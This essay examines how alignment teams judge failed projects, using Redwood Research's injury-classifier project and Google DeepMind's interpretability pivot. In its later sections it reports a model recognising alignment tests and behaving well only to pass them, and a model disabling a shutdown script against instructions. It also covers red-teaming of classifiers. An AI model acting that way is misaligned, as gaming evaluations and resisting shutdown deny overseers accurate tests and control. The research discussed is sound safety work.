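The 30 per cent is invented, so these numbers don't describe real teams. The arithmetic does show that "at least one good thing came of it" is a very easy test to pass. A funder learns little from hearing this about a project, because a useless project would often pass too. If the team had named the platform in advance as the only benefit that would count, luck would have produced it 30 per cent of the time on the same assumptions.

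A team can make its search more informative by listing every benefit it looked for, including the ones it didn't find. It should also look just as hard for drawbacks. Perhaps the platform needs constant maintenance, or two good engineers got so frustrated that they left the field. Kunda also found that people who want to be accurate rely more on the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate. It might help to have someone who is about to spend her own budget on the platform assess it, since she has a strong reason to find out whether it works.

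### Giving the benefit more weight

The team can fairly say that it built a useful platform, but it goes wrong if it concludes from this alone that the platform was worth two years of work. A related problem in medical research is outcome switching, in which researchers report a different measure of success from the one they named in advance.

Many alignment researchers know this worry from *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016), an essay written for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. In it, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too.

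Oliver could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. Lewis's explanation is statistical. People who run fast also tend to throw far, yet the fastest runner is unlikely to be the best thrower. One reason is that top athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Another is that there are many slightly slower runners, and one of them will probably throw farther by chance. The same goes for most pairs of qualities that are only loosely related.

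The team chose its project because it seemed the best way to find a training method. It would be surprising if the same project also turned out to be the best way to build a platform or train engineers. But it could easily have been quite good for those things, since people learn a lot from difficult work. Lewis accepts that weaker claims of this kind are much less suspicious. A team that missed its goal can believably say it got some of the value back, but it needs much better evidence to say the project was the right one all along.

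Lewis says such a coincidence is less surprising if there were few options, if the two qualities are closely related, or if a few options are far better than the rest. A small team that could realistically have done only two projects may well have picked the better one on both counts. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes one application of Lewis's idea. It argues that the best actions for people who give great weight to the far future could also be the best for everyone else, and that this would not be suspicious.

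Lewis also noticed that people who defend an earlier commitment tend to stop once they find some benefit by the new standard, without asking whether something else would do better. If they believed that this benefit was the main one, they would want to redesign their work to get more of it. The team with the platform should therefore ask whether a few software engineers could have built the same thing in six months. If the team says that capacity was the main value of its project but then proposes another project of the same kind, it doesn't seem to have taken its own conclusion very seriously.

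Lewis argues from examples and doesn't measure how often people make the mistake. He also warns against using the argument too freely. A biased person can still be right, accusations of bias are easy to return, and Eleanor should usually go on listening to Oliver. People who work in opera might know things about it that she doesn't. Similarly, members of a research team may be the only people who understand how useful their platform could be. Lewis suggests ways to tell inside knowledge from bias, such as checking whether insiders have judged related questions well. A team could show, for instance, that it had correctly predicted which of its earlier tools other people would use.

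### Remembering the benefit as an aim

By the time someone writes a retrospective, the conversations that led to the project may be three years old. People can be wrong about why they chose something even a few seconds after choosing it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

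Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had just received, while others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so their real preference still had some influence.

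This result has held up better than Staw's. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applied the method to investments and pensions, summarises later experiments in which many participants also failed to notice that someone had altered their stated preferences. This happened even when the researchers accounted for participants' attention and engagement in the task.

A team that has worked on a training method for two years will notice if it ends up with a platform instead. It might more easily forget why it preferred this project to the alternatives, since it may have decided in a few meetings and written little down. The experiment with photographs suggests that people in this position will confidently give reasons that suit what they now have. The participants had no obvious need to defend themselves, so a team's account of its aims can be false even if nobody wanted to make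 the project look better.

These mistakes can also change what people want. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People who thought they had picked Greece began to like it more. Team members might similarly come to care about platforms because they believe they always did, and choose their next project accordingly.

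As a precaution, a team can reread the proposal before writing the retrospective, and quote from it. It could learn more by asking each member to write down the original aims from memory before anyone opens the proposal. If four out of five people list building the platform as an aim and the proposal never mentions it, the team will know not to rely on its memory of the other aims.

### Can an invented reason be useful?

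Cushman thinks psychologists have been too hard on rationalization, by which he means acting first and then inventing beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which often contain useful information that people have never put into words. For example, a baby pulls back from a steep drop by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If it then concludes that heights are dangerous, Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because the belief wasn't why the baby pulled back, but it is true and will be useful later.

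He accepts that the habit would be harmful if every action came from either sound reasoning or a plain mistake. Someone who wants a cookie from the kitchen but walks into the living room by mistake gains nothing by deciding that the cookies are in the living room. The question for a failed research project is whether it resembles this kind of mistake.

Replacing the goal with capacity could resemble the baby's case. An experienced researcher may have a hunch that projects with a lot of hands-on data collection turn out well. She can't explain the hunch, and a proposal needs a technical goal, so she proposes a training method. When the method fails and she says the platform made the project worthwhile, she is inventing a reason, but it may be close to what she had learned from earlier projects without being able to explain it. The laser builders Collins studied also knew more than they could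 write down.

Other psychologists have disputed Cushman's argument. Stafford's *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* questions how strong the evidence is that people rationalize at all. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) accepts that rationalization might give people access to otherwise unavailable intuitions, but rejects the claim that it is mostly right. Rationalization may work in some areas of life but fail in many important ones.

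Alignment research looks like one of the harder fields in which to learn from experience. People develop good habits when they can try something many times and see the results, but an alignment researcher may finish only a handful of large projects in a decade. The systems she is most worried about may not exist yet, so even a project that seems to go well gives her little feedback on whether it will help with them. She is probably better at guessing which projects build useful skills than which skills will turn out to matter.

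Cushman also theorizes that instincts and habits are useful because they tend to benefit the person who has them. A researcher who has spent years competing for jobs and grants may have become excellent at sensing which projects will build skills that help her career, but this gives her little insight into which projects will help anyone else.

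## What does the record of Redwood Research's injury-classifier project show?

Redwood Research's staff wrote publicly about the injury classifier before, during and after the work, so anyone can compare what they thought it was worth at each stage. This makes assessing the project less dependent on memory than assessing most projects.

### The plan

Redwood began the project in August 2021. A language model would read three sentences of a story and write the next one, and the team wanted it never to write a sentence in which someone got hurt. They trained a second model, the classifier, to judge each proposed sentence, and the system kept generating new ones until the classifier accepted one. Because the stories were fan fiction, the labelling rules had to cover characters who weren't human. Injuries to skeletons and robots didn't count, and the people who labelled the data had to ask about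 vampires and the Terminator.

Redwood's staff used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. They worried about powerful AI systems that behave well almost all the time but could cause a catastrophe with a single action. Their main method was *adversarial training*, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail and then training it on those failures.

Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's announcement of the project, wasn't sure how literally to take "never". He suggested "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there" (a system that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three nines). The plan also required that readers find the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. Once the team knew of no more unsafe outputs, it planned to offer a bounty to anyone who could find one.

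Shlegeris gave three main reasons for the work, all technical. The methods might be early versions of the ones people would eventually use on dangerous systems, and they could serve as a baseline for judging cleverer methods. He also wanted people to be able to guarantee the worst-case behaviour of the best models at every stage of AI development, which meant starting with the models of the day. He then gave the "more mundane reasons" in one sentence.

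Paul Christiano, who had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, argued more directly while the work was at an early stage that it would build capacity. He wanted AI companies to have large departments that try hard to make a model misbehave before anyone relies on it. He thought this was much more likely to go well if some people already had years of practice and everyone understood what good work looked like. This is a serious argument, and he made it before the results, but it supports this type of work in general and does little to show that Redwood's team should practise on this task.

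Christiano also pointed out that a dangerous AI system might wait for its chance to do harm, whereas Redwood's model would fail through "honest mistakes", such as not understanding a sentence. He guessed that this weakness made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundred times less useful.

In the October 2021 forum session, Redwood's staff counted capacity as part of the organisation's value. They doubted that anyone would apply the classifier project's process itself to the problems they really cared about, but expected that sorting out the practical details would make it easier to test more advanced techniques later. They also hoped that AI companies would adopt safety techniques more readily if someone had already solved the practical problems and experienced people were available to help.

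Redwood also wrote that a project that didn't work could still provide a useful null result, but that it would look worst if the team could have worked out beforehand why it wouldn't succeed. Critics later argued that this was true of the classifier.

### The first results

In his conversation with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalls that Redwood's leaders had decided by late 2021 that the project had gone pretty well. He now thinks that judgment was perhaps a little premature. Redwood announced the project's results in May 2022.

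*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports that, without a filter, about 2.4 per cent of the new sentences introduced an injury. With the first version of the classifier, which the team set to reject anything slightly doubtful, the figure fell to about 0.003 per cent, and the stories were almost as good as before. The team could hardly measure anything lower, because it had labelled about 100,000 test passages and the estimate depended on just two failures.

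The team reached this impressive figure before doing any adversarial training. Afterwards the estimated failure rate was 0.002 per cent, too close to the earlier figure to count as an improvement. Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to break on purpose. Contractors looking for failures with software tools that Redwood had built took 26 minutes to find one instead of 13, but the team had hoped that nobody would be able to find any.

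In May Redwood presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive AI systems substantially less likely. One reader asked whether the project had worked, since it seemed only to have doubled the effort needed to find a failure. A team member replied that they had made real progress but had hoped for more. The most disappointing number was therefore public from the start, and readers could see what it meant.

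Ziegler and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the first contribution they list is highlighting the problem of high-stakes reliability and reporting an initial project on it. That standard is much easier to meet than building a classifier that nobody can break. "Exploratory" is probably a fair description of what the team had done, but Redwood had described the goal differently the year before.

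In the May announcement, the team also wrote that the project had seemed conceptually simple at first but had raised many subtle questions and taught them a lot. Redwood credited the project with intellectual benefits before it conceded that the project had fallen short, which counts against the idea that Redwood invented those benefits as an excuse.

Redwood later changed its mind about some of what it had learned, however, so a team's sincere account of a project's lessons can be wrong. The original plan had a second stage, in which Redwood would train a story-writing model to avoid injuries without a filter. In May the team said it no longer thought this stage was very important, because it would mainly save computing time. By September it thought that such a model would have been a better end product than a classifier, for a different reason. Redwood later added a note to the May announcement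 saying that it no longer fully stood by its conclusions about these questions.

### The retrospective

In August 2022 Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He was blunter the next month in Redwood Research's retrospective, where he wrote that the team had fallen well short of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished.

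By then, Redwood had trained the classifier on about 6,000 adversarial examples, but the model was small and hadn't learned much from them. When the team set it to reject only passages it rated more likely than not to contain an injury, it let through more than 99 per cent of a fresh set of these examples. Labellers had marked 79 per cent of the similar training examples as containing an injury. In use, the filter was much stricter and would have caught more of the fresh examples. But Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, took only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character dies instantly and gruesomely, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury.

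There was also outside pressure for a less flattering account. Shlegeris says that many people complained about the first version of the paper, and that Holden Karnofsky was the most helpful of them. Karnofsky was joint head of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, and sat on Redwood's board. Most funders know much less than he did about the projects they pay for, so they may find it harder to push for such an account.

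In its retrospective, Redwood credited the project with value as a learning experience, but wrote in the same sentence that it had produced much less alignment progress than the team had hoped. Redwood didn't claim that the learning made the project worthwhile, or that learning had been the aim all along. It also didn't claim a clear negative result, since its own poor training choices might explain why the method had done so little.

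Redwood wrote that it had learned a lot about how to run this kind of project, a claim too vague to check. But it also drew conclusions specific enough that evidence could show them to be wrong.

| What Redwood concluded | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The team should have collected the most blatant failures. Contractors had mostly supplied borderline ones. | A classifier trained on blatant failures makes just as many of them. |
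| The team should have retrained the classifier after many small batches of examples. It did so only once while using its final tools. | Frequent retraining works no better than training on one large batch. |
| Much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise artificial examples. | The improvement is just as large on examples that look like ordinary stories. |
| The team should have chosen a task that a model can fail badly only if it is capable. | Weak models still fail such a task often, or capable ones can't learn to avoid failing. |
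| The tools would help contractors more with blatant failures than with weak ones. | A timed comparison shows no extra benefit. |

Redwood planned to investigate the first two of these lessons next, using simpler tasks where a computer could check the answers. This is to its credit, because it suggests the team wanted to find out whether the lessons were right and not only to sound wiser.

The lesson about choosing a better task was not entirely new. Christiano had raised the problem of honest mistakes near the start. Shlegeris had discussed it in the announcement and proposed ignoring failures that the story-writing model didn't understand either. The project may have taught the team how much the problem mattered, which is useful to know, but they had spotted it before they did most of the work.

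### How good were the tools?

The tools are the clearest example of capacity in the project, and Redwood's estimates of their value fell as the measurements improved. In May 2022, Redwood calculated that finding a failure by labelling random passages would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tools could find one for about $8, which it described as roughly 1,000 times cheaper. A reader objected, and Redwood agreed, that this was the wrong comparison because a contractor deliberately looking for failures would do far better than chance even without the tools.

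Ziegler and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up from what they call an informal experiment. When Redwood later compared contractors with and without the tools, those with them were twice as fast. Redwood added that the failures being found were only weak ones, and guessed that the tools would help more with blatant ones. That may be true, as its own staff felt that the tools sped them up a lot. Still, anyone justifying the project by the tools it built would have relied on a much larger speed-up in May than in September.

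Redwood also had less use for this capacity than one might expect. A reader of the retrospective asked why the team was stopping when it had so many ideas for doing better. Ziegler answered that it could learn faster in simpler settings, and that the changes he had described would basically mean starting from scratch. The new tasks didn't need human contractors, so the team had little immediate use for its labelling interface or its experience of managing labellers. It had also collected nearly 400,000 labelled passages, which would have cost around $130,000 at the price Redwood quoted in May. Moving on may well have been the right decision, but if the best next step makes so little use of what a project built, those things probably weren't worth much to the team.

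### Output and funding in 2023

In 2023 the group of anonymous critics wrote that Redwood's research had been underwhelming for the money it had received. By then Redwood had received just over $21 million, about $14 million for its own operations and the rest for Constellation, an office that it ran and shared with other organisations. The critics compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. They wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding but had not produced 3.5 times as much value.

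That ratio seems to include the money for the office. Without that money, Redwood received a little over twice as much as the Berkeley centre. The critics also acknowledged that Redwood compared better by staff size, since the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment.

The classifier accounts for only part of Redwood's spending. Shlegeris remembers about six technical staff working on it at first, then more, and only four after the first six months. This suggests the project took very roughly six years of researchers' time by September 2022. At the salaries the critics estimated for Redwood's engineers, that would cost between $900,000 and $1.5 million, not counting contractors, computing and management. Most of the argument about funding was therefore about Redwood as a whole.

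The critics called the classifier's failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models robust to adversarial examples, with little success. The critics thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading more of this work and talking to specialists. If they were right, the project failed by the standard Redwood's staff had suggested in October 2021, and the team could have learned much of its lesson at less expense.

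It isn't clear that the critics were right. Jacob Steinhardt, Redwood's academic adviser, replied that any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight. Another commenter thought the critics had picked the wrong comparison, because much of their evidence came from image recognition, while Redwood's work was closer to research on text in which people write difficult examples by hand. This commenter guessed that about a hundred such papers already existed, but still thought the approach was underexplored and was glad Redwood had tried it.

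Nuño Sempere, another commenter, objected that the critics hadn't shown how $20 million could have bought better research. He added that an institution may be much easier to expand than a collection of grants to individuals. Thomas replied to this point that Redwood expected most of its value to come from futures in which it produced more research value per dollar than it had in the past.

This is a capacity rationale for the whole organisation. Redwood's staff had said something similar in 2021, when the classifier had few results, so the rationale isn't post hoc. But it is very hard to disprove, because almost any young organisation can say that its best work is still to come, and poor work so far does not contradict that. Thomas could have made the claim much more informative by saying how much more productive he expected Redwood to become, and by when.

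The claim also depends on people staying at Redwood, or at least in the field. The critics reported that around ten people had left Redwood, which had employed between 6 and 15 researchers at a time. Some of the capacity the project built may have left with them. If they went on to do alignment research elsewhere, the field kept that capacity, which Redwood's staff had counted as a benefit from the start. Much of it was probably lost if they burned out, as the critics said some employees had.

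In reply to Sempere, the critics estimated that Redwood could have done at least as much research, of the same quality, for $4 million to $8 million over two years. They thought part of the waste came from Redwood expanding before it had a research plan it was confident in. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the money would otherwise have gone to better research. He thought Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend but too little time to evaluate grants. Someone else pointed out that Redwood had taken up some of that time too.

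These are all guesses, but they matter because even a modest amount of learning could justify the grant if the funder had no better use for its money.

### Did anyone else use the work?

In a podcast with Greenblatt, apparently recorded in mid-2025 and released about five months later, Shlegeris said the classifier project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". He said the paper hadn't had much impact on the rest of the field, although the team had been early to try several things that later became common.

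Anthropic later trained filters called constitutional classifiers, which detect when someone is trying to get a model to answer questions it shouldn't. They do a similar job to Redwood's classifier, but with a realistic definition of failure. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether Redwood's paper had been helpful. According to Shlegeris, Perez said it hadn't been, or at least not very.

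This is better evidence than most retrospectives offer. In 2021 Redwood's staff hoped that companies would benefit if someone else worked out the practical details first. This company faced the same kind of practical problems, and someone who knew the work thought Redwood had made little difference to it. The evidence is second-hand and concerns one paper and one company, and skills can also spread when people change jobs, without anyone reading the paper. But Shlegeris had no obvious reason to make the answer sound worse than it was.

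The rest of the conversation shows how easily people can think of a possible benefit. Shlegeris remembered that one feature of the tools had helped contractors work faster. The retrospective gives a speed-up only for the tools as a whole, and Ziegler wrote in it that the team had not analysed how well the individual tools worked, so Shlegeris may have been thinking of an informal impression or of the overall result. He suggested that a feature like this might have made Anthropic's contractors 10 or 20 per cent better. Greenblatt doubted that it would have mattered much, because he thought the project was limited more by employees' time.

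Greenblatt then wondered whether Anthropic had hired some of the contractors Redwood had trained, in which case Redwood might have helped after all. He immediately added that he didn't know whether the training had worked and that the idea wasn't important, "just kind of funny". Someone writing a more defensive retrospective could have presented the same idea as a benefit to the field.

### MLAB

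Unlike the classifier project, Redwood's MLAB bootcamp was designed to train people. Redwood held the three-week bootcamp for about 40 people in December 2021, while the classifier project was still running. Shlegeris had attended a coding bootcamp at 19 and liked being surrounded by people who could help when he got stuck, so he could keep programming for hours. He wanted to recreate this for machine learning.

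Because the capacity was the goal, one can count how many participants now work on AI safety. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of them do. One was a young trader who had told him he was very unlikely to give up his high salary, but now works on safety at an AI company. Greenblatt came to help with the course and stayed to do research at Redwood. The member of ARC Evals whose group had hired several people through Redwood called it the best learning experience she had had "by a fairly wide margin".

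Someone who took the course in the summer was also impressed, but got only a moderate amount out of it and would have gained much more a year or two earlier. They thought such training was valuable but might distract Redwood from its main work.

These reports come from people who liked the bootcamp or helped to run it, and they don't show how many participants would have gone into AI safety anyway. Redwood could estimate the effect better by comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed a place. A comparison like this would be much harder for the classifier team, which was small and whose members weren't chosen in order to train them.

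MLAB's participants spent a little over two years in total on the course, well under half the time that Redwood's researchers put into the classifier. The two aren't interchangeable, because a short course can't teach someone how to manage a long research project. But if Redwood had wanted the classifier project mainly for training, it was already running an alternative that took less time and had results that were easier to measure.

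### How well the capacity claims hold up

The case contains several claims about capacity, and the evidence for them varies.

| Claim | Before the results | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The field needs teams with years of practice at finding failures. | Christiano argued for this in detail. | This may well be true, but the case contains no measure of how much more skilled the team became. |
| Redwood would get better at research. | Staff said so in October 2021, apparently without a measure. | Shlegeris now thinks a one-month project would have been a better way to start learning. |
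| Solving practical problems would help with later techniques. | Staff expected this in October 2021. | Redwood's next tasks didn't need contractors, and Perez reportedly saw little influence on Anthropic's filters. |
| The tools were a useful product of the work. | Staff mentioned tools of this kind as a possible later step. | They made contractors twice as fast at finding weak failures. |

Redwood was already interested in building capacity before the classifier disappointed. It gave capacity significant weight for the organisation but much less for this project, and the project's announcement hardly mentioned it. The project did build some capacity, but there is little support for the claim that this made it worth doing, and Shlegeris's wish that he had started with something much shorter counts against that claim.

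Almost all of this evidence comes from Redwood's staff or people who knew them. It can't show how much they would have learned from a different project, or which unwritten reasons influenced them in 2021. One case also can't show how often other teams rationalize, and Redwood may be unusually candid. Oliver Habryka, who had commented on a draft of Redwood's retrospective, later praised it in a review for not trying to present the research in a positive light. A team more determined to defend its project might never have measured its tools properly or asked Anthropic whether the paper had helped, which would have left much less to compare.

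## What do other alignment retrospectives show when read beside the original plans?

Redwood's classifier project had one target, and the team could measure how far it fell short. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts, is a whole field whose researchers have had several aims at once, so they can more easily emphasise a different aim when one goes badly. In December 2025 a well-known team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up its most ambitious aim, and argued that its members' skills were valuable for other safety work. The earlier documents mostly suggest that this wasn't another case of capacity replacing a technical goal, though it resembles one.

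### The early aims

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is a detailed early account of how interpretability might make AI safer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Evan Hubinger wrote it after long discussions with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

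Olah thought the most important benefit was that people could check a model for dangerous flaws before releasing it. Next, they could design models deliberately and rely less on trial and error. They could also give a model feedback on both its answer and how it got there. Finally, he hoped people could learn about the world by inspecting the knowledge in a model, without ever letting it act, though he thought this was less likely to work out.

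Olah was unusual in believing that very strong interpretability was possible. He imagined turning a network back into code that people could read, even if the code was as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system. Google DeepMind later gave up on roughly this goal.

Hubinger's account also mentions training people. Olah wanted machine-learning researchers to care more about understanding their models. He thought this could happen by winning over existing researchers or by producing new ones, for example by converting neuroscientists and systems biologists. He had founded a journal, Distill, partly so that people could build careers on this kind of work. He expected the field to attract researchers with little compute and to offer them plenty of easy early results.

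The capacity rationale predated the pivot by six years, and Olah was open about the career benefits. But he wanted new researchers mainly to help reach the technical aims. By that reasoning, having many interpretability researchers is worth much less if interpretability turns out not to work.

Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022). None was that the field trains newcomers. The nearest was that interpretability could be a "force-multiplier on alignment research", because researchers could see why a model had given a bad answer and fix the problem faster. A small discussion group that Nanda ran rated this the best argument on the list. It is a claim about shared capacity, but it depends on the tools working.

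A list of 19 benefits is hard to prove wrong, because at least one could easily seem to come true by luck. Looking back on the post, Nanda still thought interpretability could help in many ways, and preferred keeping several in mind to depending on one "specific and fragile theory of change". That is sensible for a researcher deciding what to try next, but it makes it difficult for anyone else to say that the field has failed. However, Nanda wrote the post in one to three hours and called its ideas early-stage, so it was never meant as a proposal.

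Nanda was also building capacity in practice two years before his team published its negative results. When he spoke to Filan (2023), he had left Anthropic and was doing independent research and producing resources to help the field grow.

### A critic's case for recruitment

The most explicit argument from recruitment appears in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), written by a critic who taught AI safety courses and thought there was too much interpretability research. The critic went through Nanda's list and argued that people could usually get the same benefits more directly by other means. For instance, anyone who wants AI companies to cooperate could work on governance. The critic accepted the argument about speeding up alignment research only if the other benefits were real, and doubted most of them.

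The best reason the critic could find for interpretability was outreach, because the field is fascinating and was "very successful for recruiting new technical people". But the critic added that most of these people would probably do more good in another kind of safety work.

The critic gave some evidence of how popular interpretability was. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability was also among the hardest subjects to get into at MATS, a research training programme, and some rejected applicants lost motivation.

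These figures cover a handful of programmes, but they show why the number of recruits is weak evidence that a project was justified by the capacity it built. Some of the people who chose interpretability at ARENA had already decided to work on AI safety. If the critic was right about the alternatives, interpretability's popularity drew them away from more useful projects.

Whether the recruits were a benefit therefore depends on what they learned. If they learned only how to reverse-engineer small networks, their training wasn't worth the effort unless reverse engineering succeeds. Training that made them good at investigating AI systems in general would still have some value if reverse engineering failed. Google DeepMind's team later claimed that its own members had gained this broader skill.

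### Why Google DeepMind changed its aims

The team spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*. A language model's internal activity is hard to interpret because one artificial neuron can be involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks this activity down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The team hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand, which would make many other problems in interpretability far easier.

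Google DeepMind's team spent months judging its progress by how accurately it could rebuild the original activity from a small number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team called this a significant tactical error. The score had improved, but nobody knew how that affected what people could do with the technique. Nanda said in a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024."

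Research team leaders rarely admit this, because doing so gives up the easiest defence of half a year's disappointing work.

The team then looked for a practical test, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already let people do something they couldn't easily do otherwise. They chose to test whether sparse autoencoders could help detect when someone was asking a model for help with something harmful.

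Smith and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including some disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. They had expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on these, because a detector using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

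The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't learn even the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features could learn them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team worried that the comparison was unfair because it had not trained its sparse autoencoders on real chat conversations. Training them on such conversations closed only about half the gap.

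Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which the researchers then removed. Removing them may even have helped the linear probe to win. But the researchers added that they could plausibly have found these problems without sparse autoencoders if they had spent more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simpler methods could do similar work. A team that wanted to justify its year of work could have reported that sparse autoencoders helped and left out that other methods might have worked too.

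Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening, but wouldn't have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had also been disappointed when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. Because of all these results, the team decided to put less effort into the technique, but kept it for exploring mysterious behaviour. In September 2025, Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", although the number of researchers had grown from a handful to hundreds in five years.

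The team gave other reasons for its change of direction in December. Newer models behaved in ways that mattered for safety, such as recognising tests, so researchers could study these problems directly. Many existing techniques worked poorly on models that reason at length or use tools. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts could compensate, which made it hard to tell what the disabled part had been doing. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years.

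Most of these reasons rest on the team's observations, and the March test could have come out the other way. This fits the definition of a reassessment much better than that of a rationalization. Daniel Tan had expressed a similar disappointment with mechanistic work a year earlier in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, where he explained that he wanted to understand a model's goals and beliefs.

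Later evidence also suggests that the team was right about the technique. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result weakens the hope that the technique finds a model's true concepts. The result is not evidence about the team's honesty in 2025, because the team could not have relied on a paper that didn't yet exist.

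### Skills as a reason for the next project

After explaining why it had given up on near-complete reverse engineering, Google DeepMind argued that interpretability researchers had "valuable skills, tools, and tastes that transfer well" to other problems. The team said its members knew how to work with a model's internal activity, could investigate one strange behaviour in depth, and were used to testing explanations when nobody knew the right answer. They also had tools for noticing things they hadn't thought to look for.

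Unlike Olah in 2019, the team claimed that these skills were useful even if the original programme failed. It used the claim to decide what to do next, not to argue that the earlier work had been worthwhile. A team can sensibly choose work that suits its skills even if it regrets the project that built them.

Other people may still use the same skills to justify the earlier work, so the quality of the evidence for those skills matters. The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers recorded the model's internal activity on one prompt that suggested a test and another that suggested a real user. They used the difference to make the model less aware that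 it was being tested, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

This was a useful result, and Google DeepMind thought interpretability researchers were the best people to produce it. But the method was very simple. It subtracted one pattern of activity from another, which an engineer could probably learn to do in a few days. Nanda called it "incredibly stupid" and thought the field's ambitious attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent much effort, did no better.

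The researchers' experience may have mattered more for checking the result. Changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, so they had to make sure the model was behaving badly because it no longer noticed the test, not because they had damaged it. That takes judgment, some of it probably tacit, but nobody has shown that people needed years of reverse engineering to acquire it.

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* later describes a second example, from the Google DeepMind team's own work. An AI model was solving maths problems on a computer and knew that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

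Here the researchers didn't look inside the model at all. They were careful to test their explanation, and that habit may well have come from interpretability research, but the team accepts that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability". The example therefore supports the claim that these researchers are good at investigating models, but gives little support to the claim that interpretability was the way to develop that skill.

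### Did the researchers move the goalposts?

The new programme is closer to the early aims than it first appears. In 2019, Olah's first priority was already checking models for flaws. His team measured progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools. Hubinger also described the team's work on "model diffing", which means finding how two models differ. In 2025 Smith and colleagues listed model diffing among the directions they would explore next, and Google DeepMind praised a newer version of the auditing game, in which researchers tried to discover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model.

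Google DeepMind therefore kept aims that people in the field had stated before the disappointing results, but it lowered the standard. In 2019 Olah hoped for tools that would reliably catch any problem, whereas the 2025 team was satisfied with partial understanding if it helped with a particular problem. But the team said so openly and listed the goals that still seemed far out of reach.

In a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic thanked Nanda for this openness and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The sceptic had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems and thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

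*Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* expressed doubts in 2023 about dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind then spent much of the next year on them. But the critique also questioned how researchers would use interpretability to audit a model like GPT-4, and two years later Anthropic's researchers used a model's internal activity in an audit before release. Looking only at the first prediction makes the critique seem more prescient than it was.

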